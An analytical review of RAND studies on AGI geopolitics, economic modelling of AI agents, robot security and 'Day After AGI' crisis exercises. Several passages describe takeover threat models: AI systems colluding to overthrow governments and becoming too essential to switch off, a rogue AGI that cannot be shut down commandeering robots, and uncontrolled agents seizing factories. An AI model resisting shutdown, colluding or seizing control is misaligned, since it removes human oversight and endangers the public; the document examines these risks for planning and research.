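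AGI is cheap in The Wild Frontier. Thieves steal models or developers publish them, and new manufacturers sell the chips, so companies, criminals and political radicals can use AGI for their own ends. Some reckless developers build superintelligence. Accidents damage critical infrastructure, and governments lose power as they struggle with many crises at once.

This scenario would not hold if AGI stayed expensive, and might not hold if defences were good. In the coalition future, widespread AGI makes society safer because people can use it to fight off cyberattacks more cheaply. The authors compare the situation with the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many other states would build the bomb. Few did, but a bomb requires rare materials and large plants, whereas anyone can copy a model once it is online.

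The Corked Bottle begins with an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree to a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue development at a slower pace, while watching each other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or economic growth. The scenario requires the accident to happen early enough for a treaty to help, and AGI to remain so expensive that monitors have only a few places to inspect. Proof that one side was cheating could end the arrangement. The authors say the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the game that RAND later used to study the AGI race.

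"Halt" is an odd label for this future. The report defines a halt as development stopping before AGI exists and therefore having no effect on geopolitics, yet in the story the two strongest powers continue development and their suspicions make the world highly unstable. The treaty stops only the spread of AGI to smaller actors. In the simpler draft that the interviewees saw, fear of AGI led to rules strict enough to prevent further progress. The authors apparently added the cheating in revision and kept the old label. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), RAND's newsletter item on the report, describes the future as a halt and leaves out the cheating.

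### When one actor leads

The New '90s takes its name from the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development, working closely with American companies, and decides against spreading the technology widely. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind. American AGI speeds up research in fields such as biology and materials science, and the government decides who may use it. This future depends on the American lead, which could be ended by a stolen model, better Chinese chips or a new technique that needs less computing power. It also requires the United States to depend far less on other countries than it does in the coalition future. Pavel and colleagues concede that the historical parallels are weaker here.

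In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China wins because AGI suits its form of government. It uses AI to monitor its citizens and replace low-skilled workers, and it gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by selling surveillance technology and sharing computing power. Disinformation, unemployment and unrest weaken the United States, where privacy laws and public consultation also slow the adoption of AGI.

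The paper particularly emphasizes the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell an autocrat what he wants to hear, so he makes decisions on bad information. An honest AGI adviser could solve the problem. But the paper describes AGI systems as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", which is a large assumption, and the scenario The AGI Coup depends on the opposite. A system that flattered the ruler, or learned from figures his officials had falsified, would leave him no better informed. The paper also notes that many Western thinkers once feared Soviet central planning would outperform markets. Those fears proved unfounded, but AGI could remove some of central planning's weaknesses.

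The AGI Coup is the only one of the eight futures in which AI takes power. A few rich companies race to build AGI and use AI to speed up their own research, until they have systems far more capable than people. Armies and businesses hand over more and more decisions to these systems, because anyone who hesitates falls behind. The systems then work together for their own ends and become too essential to switch off.

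For that to happen, AI systems must acquire goals that conflict with human interests, people must fail to stop them, and the systems must collude and be strong enough together to overthrow governments. The authors cite evidence for some of this, including experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals and research on automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine even when it is wrong. The evidence on collusion is much weaker. Early work suggests that language models might collude, but on a far smaller scale, and the authors do not try to explain how a takeover would happen. Systems that competed or reported on one another would be far easier to contain. Even without collusion, people might voluntarily give up control for the sake of efficiency.

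In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the American lead is growing. China's leaders fear economic strangulation and permanent decline, as Japan's did before Pearl Harbor, and consider drastic action. This might include military threats against Taiwan, which dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. As in the instability problem, they would have to believe both that the first mover would gain a lasting advantage and that force could prevent it. China's nuclear weapons and its dependence on world trade might restrain them, as the authors acknowledge. Force would also achieve little if a country could keep developing AI after losing access to Taiwan's factories.

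The table labels this future "war", but the story ends with a heightened risk of a conflict that might escalate out of control, and it never describes AI development ending. Neither future in the last column therefore includes a halt. An official would learn little from either about how governments could stop AGI or what the world would look like if they did.

### How long a lead lasts

The US lead in The New '90s is one of the few assumptions in the report that outsiders can already partly check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A lead of more than a year is therefore possible but unusual.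 The United States would have to extend its average lead by at least five months and then hold it against rivals with strong reasons to catch up.

In a later set of Epoch AI scores, for example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had passed that level in November 2025, so Moonshot was about five months behind on this measure. The estimate is rough, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5, an American model released the same week.

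Kimi K2.6 is also an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. For The New '90s, this lag matters more than the gap between the two countries' best models. The US government could forbid American companies to publish an AGI, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing one. If that happened a few months after the American breakthrough, the world would start to look like The Wild Frontier, although many people still could not afford the hardware.

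Newer evidence on the American lead is mixed. In July 2026 Moonshot announced a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3. The commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Such results are weak evidence because a company can choose the tests that suit it. Computing power favours the Americans, and according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Those two are only part of China's industry, but if more computing power keeps producing better models, a gap of that size could lengthen the American lead.

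A short lead could also matter more once AI does much of the research. If AGI made research five times as fast, a leader seven months ahead would make as much progress in those months as it previously made in 35, and it might use that time to secure its position. Unless the leader used its advantage to hold the follower back, the follower would still reach AGI seven months later, and its own research would then speed up too.

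The New '90s also assumes that foreign countries are years behind in putting AGI to use, which Epoch's index does not measure. This half of the assumption is more doubtful, because the experts consulted in 2023 thought China might do better at this than the United States. The scenario would not hold if a rival were seven months behind in developing AI but ahead in using it in industry.

An official could use the index as a signpost by deciding in advance that several successive gaps of more than 12 months would support the assumption. By that standard, the assumption looked vulnerable in the data to May 2026. Dewar and colleagues warned planners to look for signposts that a rival could deliberately make misleading. This is one of them, because test results cover only models that outsiders can test, and a developer that wanted to seem further behind could keep its best model secret.

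### The weight of centralisation

In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development". They list five other factors: US–China competition, relations between governments and companies, the capacity for international governance, the difficulty of alignment, and economic and social disruption. In the appendix on the interviews, they more cautiously describe centralisation as critical but not the only thing that determines the outcome.

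The table alone cannot support the stronger claim. All four outcomes appear in both rows, so knowing only that development was decentralised would not rule out any of them. This overlap follows from the decision to write a story for every cell, so it is not evidence that centralisation doesn't matter either. Centralisation could still matter a great deal if it changed the odds, for example by making an American advantage three times as likely, but the paper does not estimate those odds.

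The interviews provide some support, because experts regularly raised centralisation, but they were partly prompted to do so. Two of the prepared questions were about what would happen if private companies led AI development or if the US government took it over by nationalising computing resources. People who have just answered those questions are likely to think that control over development matters. The appendix also does not show how many of the 26 experts rated centralisation above other factors, such as alignment.

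Many interviewees thought a few AGI systems would be easier to govern than many. If each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance a year of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 6 per cent with three developers and about 64 per cent with 50. This is a good reason to think that the number of developers strongly affects the risk of accidents and misuse. But the interviewees also worried that concentrating AGI in a few states or companies would threaten democracy.

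The degree of centralisation is a much weaker guide to whether the United States or China comes out ahead, which depends mostly on other differences between the futures. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads and The Wild Frontier are both decentralised. In the first, AGI does not favour attackers, and allies can still restrict its inputs. In the second, AGI is cheap and nobody can contain it. The New '90s and The AGI Coup are both centralised, and differ mainly in whether people can control the systems they build.

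Centralisation is also partly a result of other factors. In The New '90s, the US government takes control because AI favours attackers. The authors acknowledge that the two axes affect each other, because cheaper training makes it harder for one country to dominate, and political decisions before AGI arrives help determine how many actors can build it. If cost and the balance between attack and defence determine how centralised development is, they may be more fundamental than centralisation.

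The rows also fit some scenarios poorly. The AGI Coup appears under "one actor", but it has several companies racing one another and many AGI systems. Authoritarian Advantage depends less on China developing AGI alone than on China adopting it better.

Another reason for building the table around centralisation was that governments can influence it through export controls, research funding and rules on who may develop AI. That makes it a useful axis for policymakers, who can do little about whether AGI favours attackers. But a factor can be easy to influence without being the most important. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of futures from the British government's science office, avoids suggesting that one factor matters most by starting from six critical uncertainties and combining them into five stories. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations,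 so GO-Science also had to rely heavily on judgement.

### Three policy implications

Pavel and colleagues draw three general implications for US policymakers from the futures, but no detailed recommendations. They think several of the favourable futures depend on investment in American leadership in AI research, development and recruitment. They consider alliances built around shared principles for governing AGI crucial in the futures that protect US interests. They also say robust safety and alignment protocols may be necessary whatever happens between states.

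The case for safety work is the strongest, because every favourable future, including Authoritarian Advantage, the best one for China, requires AGI that people can control. Planners facing deep uncertainty should favour work that, like this, is useful under many different assumptions.

American leadership is less certain to help. It does so in the coalition future and in The New '90s, but Mushroom Cloud Computing begins with China's fear of it. The authors recognise this tension and call for a balance between technological competition and strategic stability, but they don't explain where that balance lies. Alliances are essential to the coalition future, whereas the United States can largely do without them in The New '90s. They would still be a sensible hedge, since the evidence on the size of AI leads gives little reason to count on the United States managing without them.

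The three do not include resilience. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues made it their leading recommendation, calling on governments to prepare for biological, cyber and political harm. Resilience would help most in The Wild Frontier, where denial has already failed. Nearly everyone Pavel and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 report also feared that society would not be resilient enough to cope even with an AGI that did what its makers intended.

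## Technical routes to AGI and the economic stakes

Export controls on advanced chips would do less to protect an American lead if AGI needed little computing power. How much it needs depends on the technical route, which Mitre and Predd leave open. In spring 2025 other RAND researchers addressed the question in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* and warned against assuming that the route was already known.

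### Doubts about scaling

Many people expected companies to reach AGI by continuing to enlarge language models, with more parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), data and computing power. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, summarises RAND's objections to this "hyperscaling". Language models' answers sound confident even when they are wrong. The models often memorise instead of reasoning, so they can fail when someone rewords a simple problem. The supply of good training text is finite, and the energy is becoming too expensive.

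Better training might correct confident errors and memorisation. Shortages of text and electricity would constrain even a model without those faults, though they might only slow progress. Many AI researchers shared RAND's doubts. In a survey covered in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought this route to AGI unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. More than 60 per cent believed that a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working largely with explicit concepts and rules.

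Models, including Moonshot's Kimi series, nevertheless kept improving into 2026. Even people looking for another route may accept that enlarging models helps. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes some of them.

RAND claimed that scaling might not be enough to reach AGI. That is harder to test than a claim that scaling was about to stop working, which this progress counts against. Recent models are also poor evidence about scaling alone, because their success may come as much from training by trial and error as from their size.

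### Other routes and chip controls

RAND's researchers recommended supplementing language models with a portfolio of other approaches for the competition with China. AEI gives physics-infused neural networks and brain-inspired computing as examples. If either succeeded, chip controls could become somewhat less effective.

Engineers build known physical laws into a physics-infused network, so the network does not have to learn conservation of energy, for example, from data. If this saved a lot of computation, a country with few advanced chips could do more with them. Some brain-inspired chips keep memory and processing together and use power only when a unit is active, much as neurons do. Export rules written for today's AI processors might not cover them, and a country that could not buy the best processors would have a strong reason to develop brain-inspired chips.

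The researchers whom Transformer describes are betting on world models, which learn from video and other observations how one action leads to another, combined with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. This approach would probably still take a great deal of computing power, so chip controls would keep much of their value. At the other extreme, some symbolic systems might run on ordinary processors that nobody could realistically control.

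A portfolio is a sensible hedge against investing everything in the wrong technology. It has a drawback for the United States, whose large supply of computing power is one of its main advantages over China. If an American laboratory discovered and published a route that needed much less computing power, Chinese developers would benefit too. There is also no settled way to decide how much to invest in each route. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues were still examining gaps in AGI forecasting methods a year later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

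### Tool World and Agent World

How much AGI would be worth also depends partly on the computing power it needs. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND economist Sytsma (2025) compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people with their work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job on their own at least as well as a person, and firms can make more of them. Sytsma uses the two futures as limits between which the real economy might fall, not as predictions.

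His main equation for Agent World is:

Y = K^α × [A × (L_human + ω × L_AI)]^(1−α)

Y is the economy's output, K is its physical capital, and A is the level of technology. L_human is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to. Sytsma sets α, which measures how much output depends on capital, at 0.35. In Tool World, L_AI is zero.

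If there are as many agents as human workers and each agent does one person's work, the term in round brackets doubles. With capital and technology unchanged, output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57 per cent. Both would soon increase, however, because higher output pays for more machines and some of the agents do research that improves technology.

The two worlds differ most in research. As knowledge accumulates, new ideas become harder to find, so an economy needs more researchers to keep finding them at the same pace. Tool World has only human researchers, each made somewhat more productive by AI, while Agent World can add AI agents as researchers by buying hardware.

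Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges such as these:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in AI hardware each year | 0.3 to 10 per cent | Roughly the 2025 level, up to something like a wartime effort |
| Extra research a person produces with AI tools | 10 to 90 per cent | Studies of existing tools, with room for improvement |
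| Human workers equal to one agent (ω) | 1 to 10 | Speculation: the top assumes work around the clock at about twice human speed |
| Human researchers equal to one agent | 1 to 20 | Speculation |
| Computation needed for one agent | 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days | An estimate of the brain's computing power |
| Earliest year agents can multiply themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Forecasts by people in the AI field |

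A petaFLOP-day is the work a computer does in one day at 10^15 operations a second. Sytsma uses the same speed as an estimate for the brain, so a working year of 2,087 hours comes to about 87 petaFLOP-days. The range therefore seems to run from an agent about as efficient as a brain to one that needs a thousand times as much computation. That difference is enough to outweigh most differences in hardware. A country with a hundredth of its rival's chips could run ten times as many agents if it alone had found the most efficient route.

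Hardware also gets 15 per cent cheaper each year in the model, so by 2045 the same money buys about 26 times as much. Once agents can help to build more agents, falling prices also raise the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports. By 2045 that number grows by about 40 per cent on the weakest setting and by another factor of 26 on the strongest.

### The growth gap

Average growth was 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 per cent without AI. On average, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. In about 2 per cent of the runs, Agent World did slightly worse, because it had few agents and they were not very productive.

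A few runs with explosive growth pull these averages up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 per cent, which would make its economy about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. That would still be an enormous gain, and it describes a typical run better than the factor of 3.6 does.

The largest growth advantage appears in economies where agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers. Sytsma puts this advantage by 2045 at 25 percentage points or more in his summary, over 15 in his introduction and over 30 in his results. All three figures describe growth late in the period, not the 20-year average. Economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain very little, which Sytsma takes to suggest that partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefits.

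The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, partly because the number of agents rises much faster than their share of the workforce. With 100 human researchers, it takes 100 agents to reach a 50 per cent share, 900 to reach 90 per cent and 9,900 to reach 99 per cent, so faster growth at high shares is unsurprising. The simulated governments also did not choose the share of agents. It was high in runs where agents were cheap or investment was large, and those conditions would also have raised growth outside research, so a government that forced its laboratories to use 90 per cent agents would not necessarily get the same result.

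### Sensitivity and omissions

The size of the growth gap depended most on the amount of computation per agent, but also heavily on the share of GDP invested in AI hardware and the productivity of agents in research. Two of these three inputs are highly speculative, and Sytsma has only limited evidence for the investment range.

The result is also very sensitive to whether agents make new ideas harder or easier to find. Sytsma models this by raising or lowering an exponent, 0.45 at baseline, by up to 0.03. A change of 0.01 can shift the growth gap by about one percentage point near the middle of the range and by up to three near the ends. No data exist to estimate how much agents would change the exponent.

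Tool World may be too pessimistic. Its tools raise output only by helping researchers, so in this scenario a program that lets an accountant work twice as fast has no direct effect on the economy. AEI mentions estimates that AI could raise growth to about 3 per cent a year without AGI. At that rate Tool World would be about a fifth richer by 2045 than at Sytsma's 2 per cent, and the advantage of agents would be smaller.

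Other assumptions favour Agent World. Sytsma treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, although he cites research finding that people and existing AI work better together. If agents still needed human partners, the size of the human workforce would limit growth. He also assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities and that agents never cause large-scale harm. He cites a RAND estimate that AI data centres could require 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times their 2022 level, but his model includes energy only indirectly, through the computation each agent needs.

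Even with capable agents available, the economic gains could come late. Sytsma's primer *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to have their full effect.

### The price of choosing tools

Sytsma compares the two worlds by asking how much Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. He discounts future output by 8 per cent a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 is worth about 21 cents in 2025. He then works out the guaranteed sum a planner would accept in place of each world's uncertain output.

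Agent World's advantage is worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner who hardly minds economic risk and 1.2 times, or about $32 trillion for the United States, to a very cautious one. Much of the advantage comes from rare runs with explosive growth, to which the cautious planner gives less weight. Both figures are totals for the whole period to 2045.

These figures can be read as the cost of choosing safer tools. For a planner willing to give up 100 times current GDP to prevent a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI, choosing tools would be worth the cost if it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If the growth gap continued after 2045, Sytsma estimates the cost at 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP, and the required reduction would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 points.

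Sytsma considers the lower figure a modest threshold because preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount. But an infinite benefit would justify any price, making an economic model unnecessary. The calculation is more useful to someone who puts a finite value on safety and can at least roughly estimate how much tools would improve it.

It also assumes that a country gets the full safety benefit of restricting its own AI, regardless of what other countries do. The model has only one economy, with no rivals, trade or war. A country that restricted itself to tools would bear the full cost, but agents built elsewhere could still harm it. The restriction would provide much more safety for the same cost if the other leading AI countries adopted it too.

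Delaying agents may cost less than giving them up altogether. Sytsma estimates that if agents could multiply a year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60 per cent of GDP in the median case, and between 20 and 380 per cent across most of the runs. A year's delay for testing would therefore cost about half the lowest estimate for choosing tools instead of agents. He also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that gradual adoption can be the best policy because it gives society time to learn about the risks.

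### Agents with bodies

Agents would need a way to do physical work to replace human labour throughout the economy, and Sytsma notes that his measure of their labour already includes robotics hardware. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if robots turned against the people around them. It first appeared as a working paper in April, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025). RAND published it as an Expert Insights paper in September, after one RAND colleague and one outsider reviewed it.

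Vermeer and colleagues think that robots will do more good than harm in most settings and that existing security practices could control many of the risks. But they worry about combining AGI with robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and carry powerful computers. Such robots would already be inside homes, workplaces and ports, so an attacker who took them over would have the access of a trusted insider. A single software update might put millions of them under an enemy's control.

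A stalker might use one hijacked drone to follow someone, while a state could direct thousands of machines at once. In the most detailed example, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About 1 million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow if robots had taken over most maintenance and few trained people were left to do it.

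Someone would still have to obtain and load the explosives. Ordinary hackers could already attempt parts of the plan, but AGI would add the ability to break into many kinds of machine and coordinate them. An attack on this scale would be much easier if the machines shared a flaw, so differences between manufacturers' systems would offer some protection. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an attack is.

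Like a human attacker, a rogue AGI could exploit this flaw. RAND also explored this danger in a crisis exercise about a robot insurgency. An AI that people cannot shut down is more dangerous if it can also move physical objects, because it no longer has to persuade or pay someone to act for it.

China could be a threat even if the United States kept its lead in AI. Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and if American buyers came to depend on them, Beijing might be able to use the robots for spying or sabotage. US export controls on advanced chips would do little to reduce this risk because it comes from imports.

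Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, encouraging specialised machines, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A robot that can only unload containers is less useful to both an attacker and its owner than one that can also drive, climb and use tools. They accept that most, perhaps all, broad restrictions would harm economic competitiveness, so specialised robots, like Tool World, have an economic cost. Sytsma's figures do not help to estimate that cost, because his model does not separate physical work from other work.

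### Who benefits

Sytsma warns that inequality could worsen as output grows if a few companies or people own the agents. Restrepo (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*, which models an economy with AGI. In the model, growth comes from adding computing power, and wages move towards the value of the computing power that could do the same work, so people who live on their wages would not necessarily share in the growth.

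At a RAND workshop in June 2024, 12 participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, approached this problem by discussing two imagined societies of 2045 in which AI had turned out well. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. The participants used backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working out what could have led to it. RAND's Pardee Center, which develops methods for planning under deep uncertainty, organised the day with the Long Run Institute and another part of RAND.

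In the scenario Rising Choir, an AI tool helps people produce goods locally and take part in direct democracy. In The Singularis, people whose abilities AI has augmented live in harmony with those who chose not to be augmented or simply haven't been. The scenarios concern powerful AI in general, and the organisers set aside existential risk from AGI. Rising Choir is still close to a Tool World in which everyone benefits, a possibility that Sytsma's comparison of total output cannot capture.

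The participants also studied earlier technologies, including machines that displaced workers in the nineteenth century. One case was the Engels pause, a period of British industrialisation when the economy grew but real wages lagged. They then discussed more flexible regulation, international cooperation and the danger of monopolies in AI.

These were ideas for further work, not findings about which policies succeed. Most participants already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, and no comparison group did the exercise without the history. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops formally test the value of the history, invite a wider range of people, and let participants write the scenarios.

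## How the Day After AGI exercises are run

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put people in the middle of a crisis and ask them what the US government should do next. Participants in the 2024 workshop, by contrast, worked back from futures in which AI had turned out well. RAND runs the exercises on a platform it calls Infinite Potential. If governments will make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, as Smith and colleagues expect, it is worth finding out beforehand what officials would need in one.

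### Two turns and a recommendation

An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who do not have to prepare. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but need not imitate anyone who has held the job. Some groups don't use roles and draw on their own experience.

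The scenarios are normally set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND chose this short interval because AI improves quickly. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, players assume that politics, foreign relations and technical weaknesses are much as they are today.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who can ask questions, on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which of its staff's proposals it should adopt, and what might follow. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, someone has attacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who did it.

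The second turn moves the story forward, in this case by a week. The crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction. In Robot Insurgency, the players learn from a new briefing that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. A group that spent the first turn planning to confront China may now need China's help. The players again recommend a course of action to the president, then consider whether their first response was sensible. In some runs they also work out what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

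### Origins in nuclear exercises

RAND used the format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force. The more than 200 participants came from government agencies, Congress, the armed services, the press and Washington research organisations. One series involved a nuclear attack on an American ally in Korea, and another a nuclear conflict between two newly armed states in South Asia. Each series led to a report on issues and options for a hypothetical president.

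Millot and his co-authors called the project exploratory. They wanted to learn how Washington's policy specialists were thinking and which policies those specialists were likely to consider. They also published the materials so that teachers could run the exercises.

In 1995 RAND applied the method to cyberattacks, then a new subject for most senior officials. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes six runs over five months of a scenario in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and the fighting extends to computer networks in the United States. The researchers revised the exercise along the way. They looked for but did not find a statistical consensus among the players on how serious the threat was. But players almost always took the threat more seriously as the exercise went on, and so did the researchers the longer they studied it.

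The players may simply have learned how weak the networks were. A few hours in a vivid emergency could also make almost any danger seem larger, though RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* reports that the players did not want to overreact to what was still largely a hypothetical problem. Separating the two effects would require a comparison group, perhaps one that spent the same time reading about network security. The AGI exercises raise the same difficulty, since they also introduce many officials to an unfamiliar danger by showing them a case in which it has already done great harm.

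### Judgements, capabilities and playbooks

For each AGI scenario, RAND asks what judgements the players were trying to make and what information they wanted, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which playbooks (response plans written and tested before a crisis) they needed.

If the players in Robot Insurgency want to shut down one manufacturer's delivery robots, they first have to judge whether those robots are dangerous. The government then needs a way to stop them, such as an off switch that still works when an attacker controls the software. It also needs a playbook that sets out who can order the shutdown, which companies to call and how to supply the hospitals that depend on the robots, because a shutdown without these plans could cause a second emergency.

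Players can answer these questions without finding the right policy or even agreeing on one. A group that splits over whether to retaliate may still agree that it needed to know who had attacked. This makes the questions better suited to a two-hour meeting than a vote on what the president should do.

### From notes to a report

A notetaker records each discussion, including needs that the players imply but do not state. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgements the players' decisions depended on, and for capabilities and playbooks that the government might want to develop. The result is a short after-action report on what came up across the runs.

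Some of the needs listed in these reports are therefore the analysts' inferences. For instance, when players in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, Smith and colleagues concluded that the government would have to know which machines were in use across the country. That inference is sensible, but a former deputy secretary asking for that information would be a different kind of evidence.

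The report on Robot Insurgency lists seven main issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks, but does not rank them by how often they came up. Backup systems for critical infrastructure, which players wanted in all four runs, and secure communications, which came up in only one, each have a numbered entry. Smith and colleagues do often state how many runs a point came up in.

Four runs are a small sample. If 70 per cent of all comparable groups would raise an issue, there is about a 24 per cent chance that four randomly chosen groups would all raise it. Four groups can therefore agree on an issue that many others would not raise. There is the same chance that all four would miss an issue that only 30 per cent of groups would raise. With ten runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 3 per cent. RAND does not choose its groups at random, which adds uncertainty beyond these figures.

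### Published exercises

Around the time the first after-action report appeared in October 2025, Girven, a member of the RAND team behind the exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 people per run. The number of runs has since risen into the hundreds.

The published reports cover very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. In another scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026).

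RAND has also run exercises in this format in Europe, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake. The second turn introduces an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer is no longer enough.

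| Scenario | Report published | Runs | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots: China starts a crash programme, then a US company claims to have AGI | 14 October 2025 | 6 | 60 to 96, at the usual 10 to 16 per run |
| Robot Insurgency: AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | 22 October 2025 | 4 | 50 officials and analysts |
| Viral Uplift: an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | 6 April 2026 | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and subject experts |
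| Business and Civil Society: leaders outside government face problems caused by AI | By mid-April 2026 | Several | Players in the roles of business and civil society leaders |
| FlowGPT, in Europe: criminals exploit a government-backed model | 1 July 2026 | 3 | 45 to 60 senior officials, at 15 to 20 per session |

RAND has published two more reports that draw on several scenarios. One is about loss of control, and the other is about economic and societal effects.

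### What the exercises can show

The exercises are good at finding gaps in knowledge and plans. Officials in the European sessions had no agreed threshold for when cyberattacks become a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding. Even one such session is useful evidence, because if 15 senior officials cannot tell when emergency arrangements should begin, either there is no rule or the people who would need it do not know it.

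Some of the gaps may not be real, because actual cabinet members would have staff, secret plans and usually more than two hours. Some part of the government may already have a capability that no participant has heard of, so officials should check before paying for a new one.

Like any scenario, an exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is. Every run of Robot Insurgency, for example, begins with a successful attack. RAND develops both turns in advance, so the second turn does not test whether the players' first decisions would have worked.

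The exercises are also a poor guide to what a real government would do, partly because the designers choose the facts and many of the options. In the 1995 exercises, RAND introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems and procedures that would keep the country functioning after an attack. Molander and colleagues report that players found the idea very attractive. It may well have been a good idea, but the players' approval is weaker evidence of that than if they had thought of it themselves. The same goes for the European officials' concern about open-weight models, since the designers had built the second turn around such a model.

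For Robot Insurgency, RAND first looked for current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added people from other security agencies, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This method is good for finding informed players, but it probably overrepresents people who already take AGI seriously. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 7 of those were principals, the most senior category.

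The groups also differed greatly in experience. Nine of the 12 members of one group were junior analysts, while another group consisted of 11 current or former officials. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. If two groups reached different conclusions, the cause could have been their experience, the revised scenario or who spoke first. The 50 people taking part were split across four discussions, and people in the same room influence one another, so the participants' opinions were not independent.

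These weaknesses matter less for training, because an official can benefit from the practice even if the other players don't resemble a real cabinet. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* presents the sessions largely as a way to prepare policymakers, business leaders and others for disruption from advanced AI.

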